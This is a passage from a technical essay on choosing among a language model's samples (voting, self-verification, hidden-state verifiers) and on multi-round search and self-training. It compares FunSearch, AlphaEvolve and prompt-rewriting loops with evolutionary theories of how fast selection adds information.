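The calculation comes from survey sampling. Interviewing ten members of one household reveals less about a country than interviewing ten strangers, because members of a household tend to be alike. Attempts at one problem are alike in a similar way, since an easy problem usually produces many successes and a hard one many failures. If ρ is the correlation between the success of two attempts at the same problem, the effective number of samples is

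n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ),

which can never exceed 1/ρ. If all problems are equally hard, ρ is 0 and every attempt counts fully. If the generator always solves some problems and never solves the rest, ρ is 1, and a second attempt at any problem reveals nothing. Bay and Yearick estimated ρ at between 0.41 and 0.61 on GSM8K and MATH, which gives a limit of about two.

Llama-3-8B-Instruct is right on 27% of attempts at 128 MATH problems, and its ρ is 0.48. With one attempt per problem, the standard error of its estimated accuracy on problems of this kind is 3.9 percentage points. Making 10,000 attempts per problem reduces the error only to 2.7 points, because the main uncertainty is whether these 128 problems are typical. Slightly more than doubling the number of problems, with one attempt at each, would reduce the error by the same amount.

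For selection, the extra attempts count for far more, since they are what raised coverage on these problems to 98%.

### Knowing when to stop

Giving every problem the same number of votes wastes compute, because easy problems need only a few votes while problems whose top answers are nearly tied need hundreds. *Best-of-∞* (Komiyama, Oba and Oyamada, 2026) uses its title to mean the accuracy that voting would reach with unlimited samples, and proposes a rule for approaching that accuracy with less compute.

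After each draw, the rule estimates the probability P that the most frequent answer so far is the model's most likely answer, allowing for answers that have not yet appeared. It stops when s × P/(1 − P) reaches a chosen threshold, where s is the number of distinct answers so far. With two distinct answers and P at 0.9, for example, this quantity is 18. Three identical answers in a row may be enough to stop, while an even split leads to more draws, up to a maximum of 100 in the experiments.

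On MATH-500 with GPT-OSS-20B, an open reasoning model from OpenAI, this rule matched the accuracy of a fixed 10 samples with an average of 3, and that of a fixed 100 with an average of about 10. It reduced the amount of generated text by a smaller proportion than the number of samples, because it stops early mainly on easy problems, which have shorter solutions.

The rule finds the most common answer sooner but cannot correct it if it is wrong. Adding a second model can sometimes make the right answer the most common one. Suppose one model gives the right answer 30% of the time and a particular wrong answer 40% of the time, while another gives the right answer 35% of the time and a different wrong answer 45% of the time. Voting on either model's samples alone would select a wrong answer. If neither model ever gives the other's most common wrong answer, an equal mixture of their samples contains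 the right answer 32.5% of the time and the two wrong answers 20% and 22.5% of the time, so the right answer wins the vote as long as no other answer is more common.

Komiyama and colleagues calculated which mixture of models would get the most problems right with unlimited samples. On AIME2025, a set of 30 competition problems, the best single model would reach 90.0% and the best mixture 93.3%, a difference of one problem. In a fairer test, which chose mixtures on one year's problems and tested them on the next year's, 106 of 165 three-model combinations matched or beat their strongest member.

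### Sharpening

When no two responses share an answer, the model that generated them can still score them. A language model assigns a probability to each token as it writes, and multiplying these gives the probability of the whole text. Huang, Block and colleagues (2024), some of whom later developed the pessimistic method, study selection by the logarithm of this probability in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*. They define sharpening as any process that shifts a model towards the responses it scores highest.

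The data-processing inequality implies that a model cannot create information it lacks by selecting among its own outputs. Huang and colleagues argue that the model can still improve because the obstacle is computational. Calculating the probability of a given response is quick, but finding the most probable response can be NP-hard, a class of problems for which no fast general method is known. A model can therefore rank a response above all others yet almost never produce it, and drawing many candidates is one way to find that response.

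Let y*(x) be the original model's most probable response to prompt x. They call a new model (ε, δ)-sharpened if it gives y*(x) with probability at least 1 − δ on at least a fraction 1 − ε of prompts. With ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.1, the new model must give the original model's most probable response at least 90% of the time on at least 95% of prompts.

The main condition is that the original model produces its favourite response, y*(x), often enough for sampling to find it. Huang and colleagues measure this by C, the average over prompts of 1 divided by the probability of y*(x). If that probability is 1% on every prompt, C is 100, and 300 draws include the favourite about 95% of the time. They prove that any method that can only draw responses and look up their probabilities needs a number of samples at least proportional to C in the worst case.

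C can be very large for long texts. If each of 200 tokens has a probability of 0.9, the whole text has a probability of about seven in ten billion. A looser version of the theory, which accepts responses nearly as probable as the most probable one, requires far fewer samples.

One of the training methods, based on reinforcement learning, also requires the model's most probable response to be more probable than every other response by some fixed factor. Otherwise, its reward is barely higher than the runner-up's. Best-of-n has no such requirement, since it selects the more probable of two responses however small the difference. However, a version of reinforcement learning that deliberately explores unusual responses can avoid the dependence on C when the model has a suitable structure.

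The definition of sharpening doesn't refer to correctness, and the most probable response may not even contain the answer with the highest total probability. For example, a generator might reach the right answer, 24, by 100 different derivations with a probability of 0.4% each, and reach 18 by one short derivation with a probability of 5%. Voting returns 24, which totals 40%, while a perfectly sharpened model returns 18.

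Huang and colleagues tested whether probable responses tend to be right. They drew 50 responses per prompt from seven models on six sets of mathematics, logic and science questions, and kept the most probable. This beat a single random draw in every combination of model and task. It did not always beat greedy decoding, which takes the most probable token at each step and needs only one response. Most of the gain came within the first 10 or 20 draws.

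In some cases, drawing more samples lowered accuracy. One cause was a weak generator whose probabilities were only weakly related to correctness. Another was that short responses have higher probabilities, because there are fewer factors to multiply, so selection sometimes favoured answers that skipped the working. Dividing the log probability by the length generally gave larger gains, as did majority voting.

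The researchers also trained models on their own selected responses, so that a single sample would give some of the benefit of choosing among 50. Phi-3.5-Mini's accuracy rose by 19% on MATH relative to greedy decoding, but by only 2% on GSM8K. These figures are for the best checkpoint of each training run. Choosing that checkpoint required an answer key, so part of the reported gain may come from the key rather than the model.

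### The gap between generating and verifying

A model can also grade its own answers in words. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, measured how much this helps across several families of open models. They define the generation-verification gap as the average accuracy of a model's responses after filtering by its own verdicts, minus the average accuracy before filtering. This gap is the difference between the tested pick and the random pick when a model evaluates its own answers.

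They also use a relative gap, which divides the gain on each question by the distance between the original score and a perfect one. If filtering raises accuracy on a question from 60% to 70%, the gap is 10 points and the relative gap is 10/40, or 25%. This makes comparisons with strong models fairer, because those models have less room to improve and their mistakes are subtler.

For each question, a model wrote 128 responses and gave one verdict on each. In some runs, the verdict was the probability the model assigned to the word "Correct". In others, the model reasoned in writing and then scored each response from 1 to 10, or compared responses in a knockout tournament.

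On mathematics questions, medium and large models made consistent but modest gains when they reasoned before grading. With its best settings, the 72-billion-parameter Qwen-2 model gained 2.1 to 2.5 points from individual methods, and 3.7 points when the researchers kept only responses that passed three checks. Every model gave 10 out of 10 more often than any other score, so the scores often could not separate the candidates.

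For at least some grading methods, the relative gap rose steadily with the computation used to train the model. When one model graded another's responses, larger graders found more errors, and larger generators made errors that were harder to find. Song and colleagues conclude that the smallest models cannot improve themselves, though in one table they report a gain of 3.4 points for the smallest Qwen-2 model. The reported gains may be slightly too high because the researchers used the grading thresholds that had performed best.

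The gap almost vanished on Natural Questions, a set of trivia questions. Qwen-2 models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters answered between 14% and 41% of the questions correctly, but filtering their answers by their own verdicts changed accuracy by less than one percentage point. Song and colleagues suggest that both producing and recognising a fact depend on having learned it, so having a model check its own answers adds little.

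Sudoku gave a less expected result. On 4-by-4 puzzles, self-grading raised the 72-billion-parameter Qwen-2 model's score from 9% to 26% but made almost no difference for the smaller models, even though checking a completed grid is much easier than filling one in. Evidently, a particular model may be unable to check a task that is easy to check in principle.

When Song and colleagues repeatedly trained models on their own filtered answers, the gap fell nearly to zero within two or three rounds, at about the same rate for models of 7 to 72 billion parameters. The models then solved more problems when allowed a few attempts, but fewer when allowed many. They had apparently become more consistent partly by no longer producing rare answers, some of which were right.

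### Recognising a fact without being able to produce it

Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, trained open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters on invented facts, such as the cure for an imaginary disease. The models could tell true statements of a fact from false ones before they could produce the fact. After further training on unrelated facts, they also kept the ability to recognise the fact for longer than the ability to produce it.

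OpenAI's GPT 5.4 and Google's Gemini 3 showed a similar pattern on real data. GPT 5.4 was right 50% of the time when asked for the final score of basketball games from around 2013. It accepted 80% of the correct scores it was shown and rejected 88% of the false ones.

If those rates also held for the model's own answers, drawing scores until it accepted one would raise accuracy from 50% to at most 87%, by the accept-or-reject formula from the section on checkers. But the researchers supplied the false scores, and the model may find false scores convincing when it produces them itself. If it accepted half of its own false scores, accuracy would reach at most 62%, and if it accepted 80% of them, selection would add nothing.

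Davidson and colleagues did not test best-of-n, so their results don't contradict the near-zero gap on Natural Questions. Another of their experiments suggests that plausible errors are indeed harder to reject. When asked whether a song had held a particular position in the American music charts in a given week, models were worse at rejecting a song that had held the position a week earlier or later than at rejecting a random song from the top ten. Similarly, when the researchers retrained the open models on a changed fact, the models produced the new answer but often accepted both the new and old answers as correct.

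Raising the reasoning effort of the flagship models barely changed how often they produced or correctly judged a fact, but it made the OpenAI models more likely to accept statements, whether true or false.

### Selection by reasoning models

On mathematical problems, which offer more scope for reasoning, how well self-selection works depends heavily on the generator and the problems. Komiyama and colleagues compared ways of choosing among five answers from GPT-OSS-20B on AIME2025. The shares in the last column are calculated from their accuracy figures.

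| How the answer is chosen | Accuracy | Share of the gap recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Random pick | 76.3% | 0% |
| Self-certainty (the generator's confidence while writing) | 75.8% | −3% |
| Best of three reward models | 80.0% | 25% |
| Language-model judge, comparing answers in a tournament | 82.9% | 45% |
| Majority vote | 85.4% | 62% |
| Oracle pick | 91.0% | 100% |

The margins of error are about two and a half points, so it is uncertain whether the vote or the judge did better. The vote clearly beats a random pick, but self-certainty does not. How often a model repeats an answer can therefore help indicate whether the answer is correct, even when the model's confidence in each answer does not.

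*Parallel Test-Time Scaling with Multi-Sequence Verifiers* (Kim, Jang and colleagues, 2026) found almost the opposite ranking. The generator was a reasoning model with only 1.5 billion parameters, and majority voting was the worst selector on all five sets of mathematics problems. When small models attempt hard problems, their most common answer is probably wrong more often, as with generator B.

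Better selectors use the generator's hidden states, the numbers it computes internally for each token. One was a small network trained to predict whether an answer was right from the hidden states at the end of it. In one example, only one of 16 solutions was right, and this network gave it the highest score. Weighted voting, which adds up the scores of matching answers, rejected that solution because no other solution had the same answer. The hidden states contained evidence of correctness that was not in the answer counts.

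The researchers' verifier reads the hidden states of all the candidates together. With 64 candidates on one set of competition problems, it was right 58.7% of the time, compared with 55.2% for the best alternative, a 7-billion-parameter reward model. When the same design could read only one candidate at a time, it did no better than the small network, so its advantage came from comparing candidates.

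Voting also depends on recognising that answers such as 1/2 and 0.5 are the same, a weakness the verifier largely avoids. When Kim and colleagues replaced the program that matches answers with one that was right 89% of the time, weighted voting with the small network's scores fell from 32.1% to 30.1% on the hardest problems. With random matching it fell to 24.6%, about the accuracy of a single draw. The verifier, retrained with each matching program, lost only 0.4 points with the 89% program and 1.2 points with random matching.

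### Latent ability and new information

The plain vote is the clearest evidence of latent ability because it uses no labels and no second model. When it raises accuracy from 27% to 45%, the right answer must already have been the generator's most common answer on many problems where most of its samples were wrong. The vote provides usable information about which answer the generator favours, but no new facts.

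Kim and colleagues' verifier learned what correctness looks like in the hidden states from problems labeled with known answers, so its ability to judge answers came partly from information people supplied. Those labels were for other problems and could not have included the answers to the test questions. The evidence about each test answer came from the generator.

Neither voting nor self-judging can recover what the model never learned. Davidson and colleagues also asked models about winning lottery numbers since 2002, which appear in few texts. For some draws, the models could neither produce the numbers nor tell them from false ones. Voting or judging would then give no reason to choose the winning combination, even if it were among the samples, so finding it would require a record of the draw.

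## Search and training systems that select over many rounds

Votes, judges and reward models choose once from a single pool, so the output can be no better than the best candidate in that pool. A system that selects over many rounds builds each new pool from the previous winner, and can reach outputs that no single pool of realistic size would contain. Both the evaluator's information and its errors can accumulate over these rounds.

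### One large selection or many small ones

The biologist Richard Dawkins answered the monkey argument in *The Blind Watchmaker* (1986) with a line from *Hamlet*, "METHINKS IT IS LIKE A WEASEL", which has 28 characters, counting spaces. A monkey choosing at random among 26 letters and a space would type it about once in 10^40 attempts, so singling it out from all strings of that length takes 133 bits.

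Dawkins wrote a program that starts from a random string and makes many copies with occasional errors. It keeps the copy that matches a target string in the most positions and uses it as the starting string for the next round. With 100 copies per round, identifying the best copy conveys at most log2 100, or 6.6 bits. Twenty rounds can therefore distinguish at most 100^20, or 10^40, targets. There are 1.2 × 10^40 possible strings, so a search that can reach any of them needs at least 21 rounds.

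Dawkins's runs took 41 to 64 rounds. A search of this kind rarely gets the full 6.6 bits from a round. For example, if copying replaces each character with a random symbol 5% of the time and only one letter is still wrong, about one copy in 2,000 corrects that letter without damaging the others. Correcting it therefore takes about 21 rounds on average.

Even a search of 100 rounds would try only 10,000 strings. Selecting once from 10,000 independent random strings would usually find one with just six or seven characters right.

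The difference comes from building each new pool from the previous winner. The best of 100 random strings typically has about four characters right. Drawing 100 new random strings would typically give another winner with about four right, so the first selection would contribute nothing. If the new pool instead consists of copies of the winner made with random errors, about a quarter of them have no errors. The pool therefore almost certainly contains a string at least as good as the last winner, which preserves the results of the earlier selections.

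This works only if the evaluator scores partial success. If it checked only whether the whole phrase was right, the first winner would be an arbitrary string, and copying it would be no better than starting again. Dawkins's evaluator also contained the whole phrase from the start, so his program could find nothing he did not already know. A proof checker or test suite, by contrast, can identify a correct solution that nobody knew beforehand.

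### How many bits per generation

Biologists have long disputed how fast selection can add information to a species. In *A Speed Limit for Evolution*, Worden (2022) defends a limit he derived in 1995. If each mating pair has N offspring on average, the information expressed in the species' traits grows in the long run by at most about log2(N/2) bits per generation. The limit is about one bit for four offspring and three bits for 16. By Worden's measure, a species that goes from an even mix of blue and brown eyes to all blue gains one bit.

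Yudkowsky popularised a similar limit in *Natural Selection's Speed Limit and Complexity Bound* (2007). He estimated that selection gives mammals roughly one bit of information per generation, and that this must also cover the repair of copying errors. With one error per hundred million DNA letters, he calculated that selection could maintain at most about a hundred million meaningful letters, or 25 megabytes. He later added a warning that his simulation had failed to match the argument. Wei Dai's version of the simulation suggested that the maintainable information grows with the inverse square of the mutation rate. Yudkowsky then advised readers not to cite his calculation.

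The physicist David MacKay had reached a very different result in 1999. In his model, a genome is a string of G bits, each good or bad, and fitness is the number of good ones. The fitter half of the population breeds. If the bits start out random, fitness has a standard deviation of √G/2, and the fitter half averages 0.8 standard deviations above the mean. With recombination, children mix two parents' genomes, so they keep this average gain and still vary enough for the next selection. For a genome of 10^8 bits, the first generation gains about 4,000 good bits. With mutation alone, MacKay found a gain of only about one bit per generation.

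This is consistent with the log2 N bound, which applies to choosing one candidate. Choosing which 50 of 100 animals will breed can convey up to 96 bits, compared with 6.6 for naming the best one. More generally, Phil Goetz points out in an online comment that dividing n organisms into a fitter and a less fit half takes about n bits. The number of those bits that reach later generations depends on how the organisms reproduce. Without recombination, good letters that arise in different animals cannot come together in one descendant, so the lineages that carry them compete.

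Worden mainly objects to treating fitness as a sum. He argues that a chain of chemical reactions works only if every enzyme in it works, so fitness is at least a product of many terms. He also objects that only a privileged observer could tell good bits from bad, and that finding a good variant in the first place may take many generations.

The first objection proves less than Worden claims. Only the ranking of animals matters in MacKay's model, and if all the advantages are equal, multiplying many small ones gives the same ranking as adding them. The objection is stronger for organs in which one wrong part ruins the rest, because a good letter may have no value until several others are in place. Other results in favour of recombination also rely on additive models, such as the large speed-up for bacteria that Cohen and Kessler report in *Recombination dramatically speeds up evolution of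 finite populations*.

Watkins (2008) asked in *Selective Breeding analysed as a Communication Channel* how much information selection can maintain in a genome, rather than how fast selection can add it. He imagined a prisoner, Alice, who can send messages only by breeding fruit flies and releasing them. Her message is the rule she uses to choose which flies breed. Bob catches one of the flies, reads its genome and tries to infer the rule. The information he can recover about the rule measures what selection has put into the genome, and random drift contributes nothing to it.

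In this model too, each letter contributes equally to fitness. If copying flips one letter in a thousand, a population of identical, perfectly specified genomes can hold at most about 693 bits, because longer genomes pick up errors faster than selection can remove them. But Watkins's formulas imply that a million-letter genome in a large population with thorough recombination can hold about 100,000 bits, even though each letter is right only 69% of the time. The information is spread over many letters, as in an error-correcting code. In general, the capacity grows as 1/u² with recombination, where u is the error rate, but only as (log N)/u without it, where N is the population size.

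| Argument | What it counts | Main assumptions | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worden | Information expressed in a species' traits | A limited number of offspring; traits may interact in any way | At most about log2(N/2) bits per generation, for N offspring per pair |
| MacKay | Good letters in the genome | Many small, additive effects; recombination | About √G bits per generation, for a genome of G bits |
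| Watkins | What one genome reveals about the breeder's rule | Additive effects; thorough recombination; a large population | About 1/u² bits in total, for error rate u |

*Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution* (Hledík, Barton and Tkačik, 2022) explains much of the disagreement with a more general bound. It measures information by the KL divergence between what evolves with selection and what would evolve without it. The gain per generation is at most the population size, N, times a measure of how much fitness varies, or twice that if both parents are chosen by fitness. Strong selection on a single gene can gain much less than this bound allows. If only the carriers of one new variant may breed, selection adds one bit per unit of fitness variation, as the early limits implied. Weak selection on many genes can add up to N bits per unit.

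With an effective population of 10,000 and modest variation in fitness, the bound from Hledík and colleagues would allow 600 bits per generation. Over a million generations, that would add up to the equivalent of a tenth of the human genome. They think this is unlikely to have happened, because some selection was probably strong and some of it later reversed. The one-bit limit therefore doesn't apply to all selection, but the higher rates are upper bounds under favourable conditions and were not measured in any species.

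They also note that, in both artificial selection and search algorithms, choosing more strictly can increase the immediate gain but removes variation that later rounds could have used.

### Programs that search by writing programs

Two systems from Google DeepMind use a language model to produce the variation in this kind of search. *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (Romera-Paredes et al., 2023) describes the first, FunSearch. FunSearch's best-known result concerns the cap set problem, which in eight dimensions is to choose as many as possible of 3^8, or 6,561, points with no three on a line.

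FunSearch does not write down the points directly. The researchers supplied a program that considers the points in order of priority and adds each one unless it would complete a line. The language model writes only the function that sets the priorities. In each round, the system:

1. takes a few high-scoring functions from a store of earlier ones and puts them in the prompt,
2. has the language model write a new function in the same style,
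3. runs the new function and counts the points in the resulting set,
4. stores the function with its score if it ran correctly.

FunSearch stores functions in several separate groups, which helps preserve variety. After on the order of a million samples, it found a cap set with 512 points, when the largest previously known had 496.

Blind guessing could not have produced this result. A random choice of 512 points contains about 3,400 complete lines on average, and the best of a million such choices would still contain thousands. However, this comparison overstates the language model's contribution, because the researchers' program rules out lines whatever the priorities are. A fairer comparison would use the same program with random priorities, or random edits to the code. The evaluator provided an exact count that rewarded every extra point, and the large number of tries gave rare improvements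 a chance to occur. The language model wrote code that usually ran and sometimes improved on its examples.

AlphaEvolve (Novikov et al., 2025) uses stronger language models than FunSearch to edit whole programs, and typically needs thousands of samples where FunSearch needed millions. Its most widely reported result is a method for multiplying two 4-by-4 complex matrices with 48 multiplications, compared with 49 for the previous method, which applies Volker Strassen's 1969 algorithm twice. Anyone can check the new method by working through the algebra.

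The number of samples understates the number of attempts here. For matrix multiplication, AlphaEvolve evolved programs that search for a method by numerical optimization from many random starting points, so one sample from the language model could lead to a very large number of further attempts by ordinary computation.

Novikov and colleagues also removed parts of the system to test their contributions. In one version, the language model always received the original program instead of earlier winners, which turns the search into one large selection. In another, they used only a small language model. The full system outperformed both versions on the two kinds of problem tested. These comparisons are more direct evidence than the discoveries that both the generator and the accumulation of winners mattered. The credit cannot be divided into fixed shares, though, because a better generator makes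 each round more useful.

### When a model rewrites its own instructions

Cap sets can be scored exactly, but many systems that improve themselves rely on a small sample of test questions, so every round of selection also favors candidates that scored well by luck. Hu and Tang, cited earlier for their use of the breeder's equation, measured this effect over a whole search.

In their experiments, a Qwen language model rewrote its own instruction for a task. In each generation it received the current instruction and four examples of failures, and wrote four new versions. The loop scored these on a selection set of 16, 64 or 256 questions, which stayed the same in every generation, and adopted the best version if it beat the current instruction. The researchers also scored instructions on 600 separate questions that the loop never used. The tasks were sorting questions by the type of answer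 they need (TREC), sorting bank customers' queries (Banking77), and school mathematics (GSM8K).

Most of the improvement came at the start. The first rewrite of a one-sentence instruction often helped, but after that only 4% to 39% of rewrites were better than the instruction they would replace. When a newer model, Qwen3.5-4B, improved its own instruction, the first generation accounted for at least 90% of the final gain on average. Running many rounds of selection helps little when the generator rarely produces a better candidate.

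The main study had eight runs per condition and a written plan fixed before the first run. With 16 questions, the final score exceeded accuracy on the separate questions by 13 to 20 points, compared with 1 to 5 points with 256.

Hu and Tang then started Qwen3.5-4B from an instruction that was already good, and also tested GEPA, a published prompt optimizer that keeps many candidate instructions. The table compares each search's gains on its own selection set with its gains on the separate questions.

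| Search | Task | Selection questions | Recorded gain, in points | Gain on separate questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loop from a good instruction | TREC | 16 | 12.5 | −2.2 |
| Loop from a good instruction | TREC | 256 | 5.4 | 4.3 |
| Loop from a good instruction | Banking77 | 16 | 14.1 | 0.0 |
| Loop from a good instruction | Banking77 | 256 | 3.3 | 1.8 |
| GEPA | TREC | 16 | 38.8 | 19.2 |
| GEPA | Banking77 | 16 | 18.8 | 1.2 |
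| GEPA | GSM8K | 16 | 6.2 | −0.9 |

Each loop row comes from only four runs, so the individual figures are imprecise, but the pattern also appears in the larger planned study. A choice among four rewrites and the current instruction conveys at most 2.3 bits per generation. With 16 questions, much of that information can be about those questions rather than the task.

Reusing the selection set can also cause lock-in, where an instruction that scored well by luck keeps its place over a better one. Suppose the current instruction has a true accuracy of 60% but got 12 of the 16 questions right, or 75%. A new version with a true accuracy of 70% would need 13 right answers to replace it. If the two versions' results on those questions are independent, this happens only about a quarter of the time, so the loop usually rejects the better instruction.

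The same mechanism can also keep the loop from adopting bad changes. With 16 questions, when a change replaced an instruction that had already been selected, its measured gain was too high by 5.2 points on average, compared with the 9.7 points implied by a model that assumes fresh questions each time. Hu and Tang consider this consistent with lock-in, though they did not isolate the cause. In one small test with three runs, drawing a new selection set every generation did not increase the final gain.

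**Stricter acceptance rules.** If most adopted changes owe something to luck, an obvious remedy is to demand stronger evidence. The researchers compared simple acceptance of any improvement with three stricter rules, using small selection sets:

- A standard significance test gave up most of the available gain on TREC. It finished 7.4 points behind simple acceptance with one model and 12.3 points behind with another.
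- A rule that chose the winner on half of the questions and confirmed it on the other half finished 1.6 points behind on average, with a standard error of 1.2.
- A rule that estimated the real gain from the results of an earlier trial finished 2.1 points behind, with a standard error of 1.1.

None of these rules improved whole runs, although estimates like the third rule's did improve single decisions on fresh questions. A strict rule rejects useful changes along with harmful ones, and most of the gain comes from useful changes made early.

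Scoring on 256 questions instead of 16 raised the smaller model's real gain on TREC from 13.7 to 24.2 points but made no clear difference on GSM8K. GEPA did about as well with 16 questions as with 256, perhaps because scoring on fewer questions left enough of its budget for about ten times as much search.

Estimating the gain without bias is easier than increasing it. The researchers scored the first and the latest instruction on 64 questions that the loop had never used for selection. This used about a tenth of the resources that the loop's own scoring did with 16 questions, removed the average bias, and cut the typical error from 15.5 points to 5.7. An error of that size can still hide a gain of a few points, so they recommend reporting the error alongside the result. Their experiments cover only written instructions and fairly small models, and it is uncertain how far the figures apply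 to agents that rewrite their own code.

### Training on the winners

A developer can also store a search's choices in the model by training it after each round to imitate the kept outputs, then sampling the next pool from the retrained model. *Selection As Noisy Channel*, a teaching post on evolution, points out that selection without recombination has the same mathematical form as Bayes' rule. Each type's share is multiplied by its fitness, and the shares are then rescaled to add up to 1. A model that imitated the kept outputs perfectly would undergo the same update.

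If a model learns to imitate its selected outputs perfectly, a few small selections have the same effect as one very large selection. The best of 16 draws ranks below u, the rank used earlier, with probability u^16. A model retrained on such winners produces outputs with that distribution, so the best of 16 draws from it ranks below u with probability u^256. After a third round, the result matches the best of 4,096 draws from the original model, although the developer drew only 48 candidates per prompt in total.

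The same arithmetic applies to a flawed reward model. If quality peaks at 43 draws, as in one of the earlier examples of overoptimization, the second round goes far past that peak. Real training imitates the selected outputs imperfectly, and on long texts the model has to generalize from a few of them to outputs that nobody has scored.

Retraining also can't remove errors that the checker makes consistently. The earlier checker accepted 95% of right answers and 5% of wrong ones, and 68% of the answers it accepted were right, so a perfectly retrained model would be right 68% of the time. If the checker's errors are random and independent on each check, a second round raises this to 98%. If the checker always accepts the same wrong answers, the retrained model learns to produce them, the checker accepts all of the model's answers, and a second round leaves accuracy at 68%.

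The control experiments with random rewards provide the clearest evidence that an evaluator's information can enter a model. In Mao and colleagues' comparison, only the runs with correct rewards succeeded consistently on new problems. The runs with correct rewards and those with random rewards started from the same model and rewarded its own responses, so the consistent success must have come from the link between the rewards and the answer key. The key did not contain the answers to the new problems, so the model must have learned something more general, perhaps including how to present an answer as well as how to work it out.

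Without an outside evaluator, the gains are smaller, and Song and colleagues found that they almost stop after two or three rounds. This fits the idea of sharpening, in which training makes a model more likely to give the answers it already favours.

It is hard to tell whether training with an outside evaluator creates a new ability or makes a rare one common. In Bhatnagar's image experiments, the original model, given enough attempts, solved half of the prompts that only the further-trained model had solved before. The other half remain undecided, because the original model might have solved them with still more attempts. The distinction may matter little to users, since few could wait through thousands of attempts for one image.

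Hu and Tang cite a 2026 audit which found that apparent gains from self-training can be artifacts of the evaluation. A convincing experiment would train one model on selected outputs and another on the same number of randomly chosen outputs, then test both on new problems with an evaluator that was not used for selection.

### Searches that nobody reports

The number of failed searches before a cap set was found doesn't affect whether it is valid, but it matters when someone uses the discovery to predict what the method will do next or how much searching a success will take.

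Suppose 200 teams each apply the same system to a different open problem, and each has a 1% chance of success. On average, two teams will succeed. If only the two successful teams publish, readers see two successes and no failures, just as they would if only two teams had used a system that always works. The published solutions are correct in both cases, but another team that adopts the system has a 1% chance of success in the first case and is certain to succeed in the second.

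A published result can be the best of several attempts. Romera-Paredes and colleagues state that they ran several experiments on some problems to get the best results they report, because their method involves randomness, so another user should not expect the same results from a single run.

Novikov and colleagues gave a more useful summary of AlphaEvolve's results. On a collection of more than 50 mathematical problems, it matched the best known solution about 75% of the time and improved on it about 20% of the time. These percentages take failures into account, so readers can use them to estimate a success rate for similar problems. However, the researchers chose the problems, and each one needed a score that a computer could calculate.

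The number of attempts matters as much as the list of problems. If a system gets the same number of attempts at each of 100 open problems and solves two, its coverage at that budget is 2%. If people keep trying for a year and the total reaches ten, the system may not have improved. Users may have made thousands more attempts, focused on the problems that looked most promising, or included their own ideas in the prompts. Without a record of those attempts, readers can't tell how much the generator, the users' guidance and the number of attempts each contributed to the eight additional solutions.
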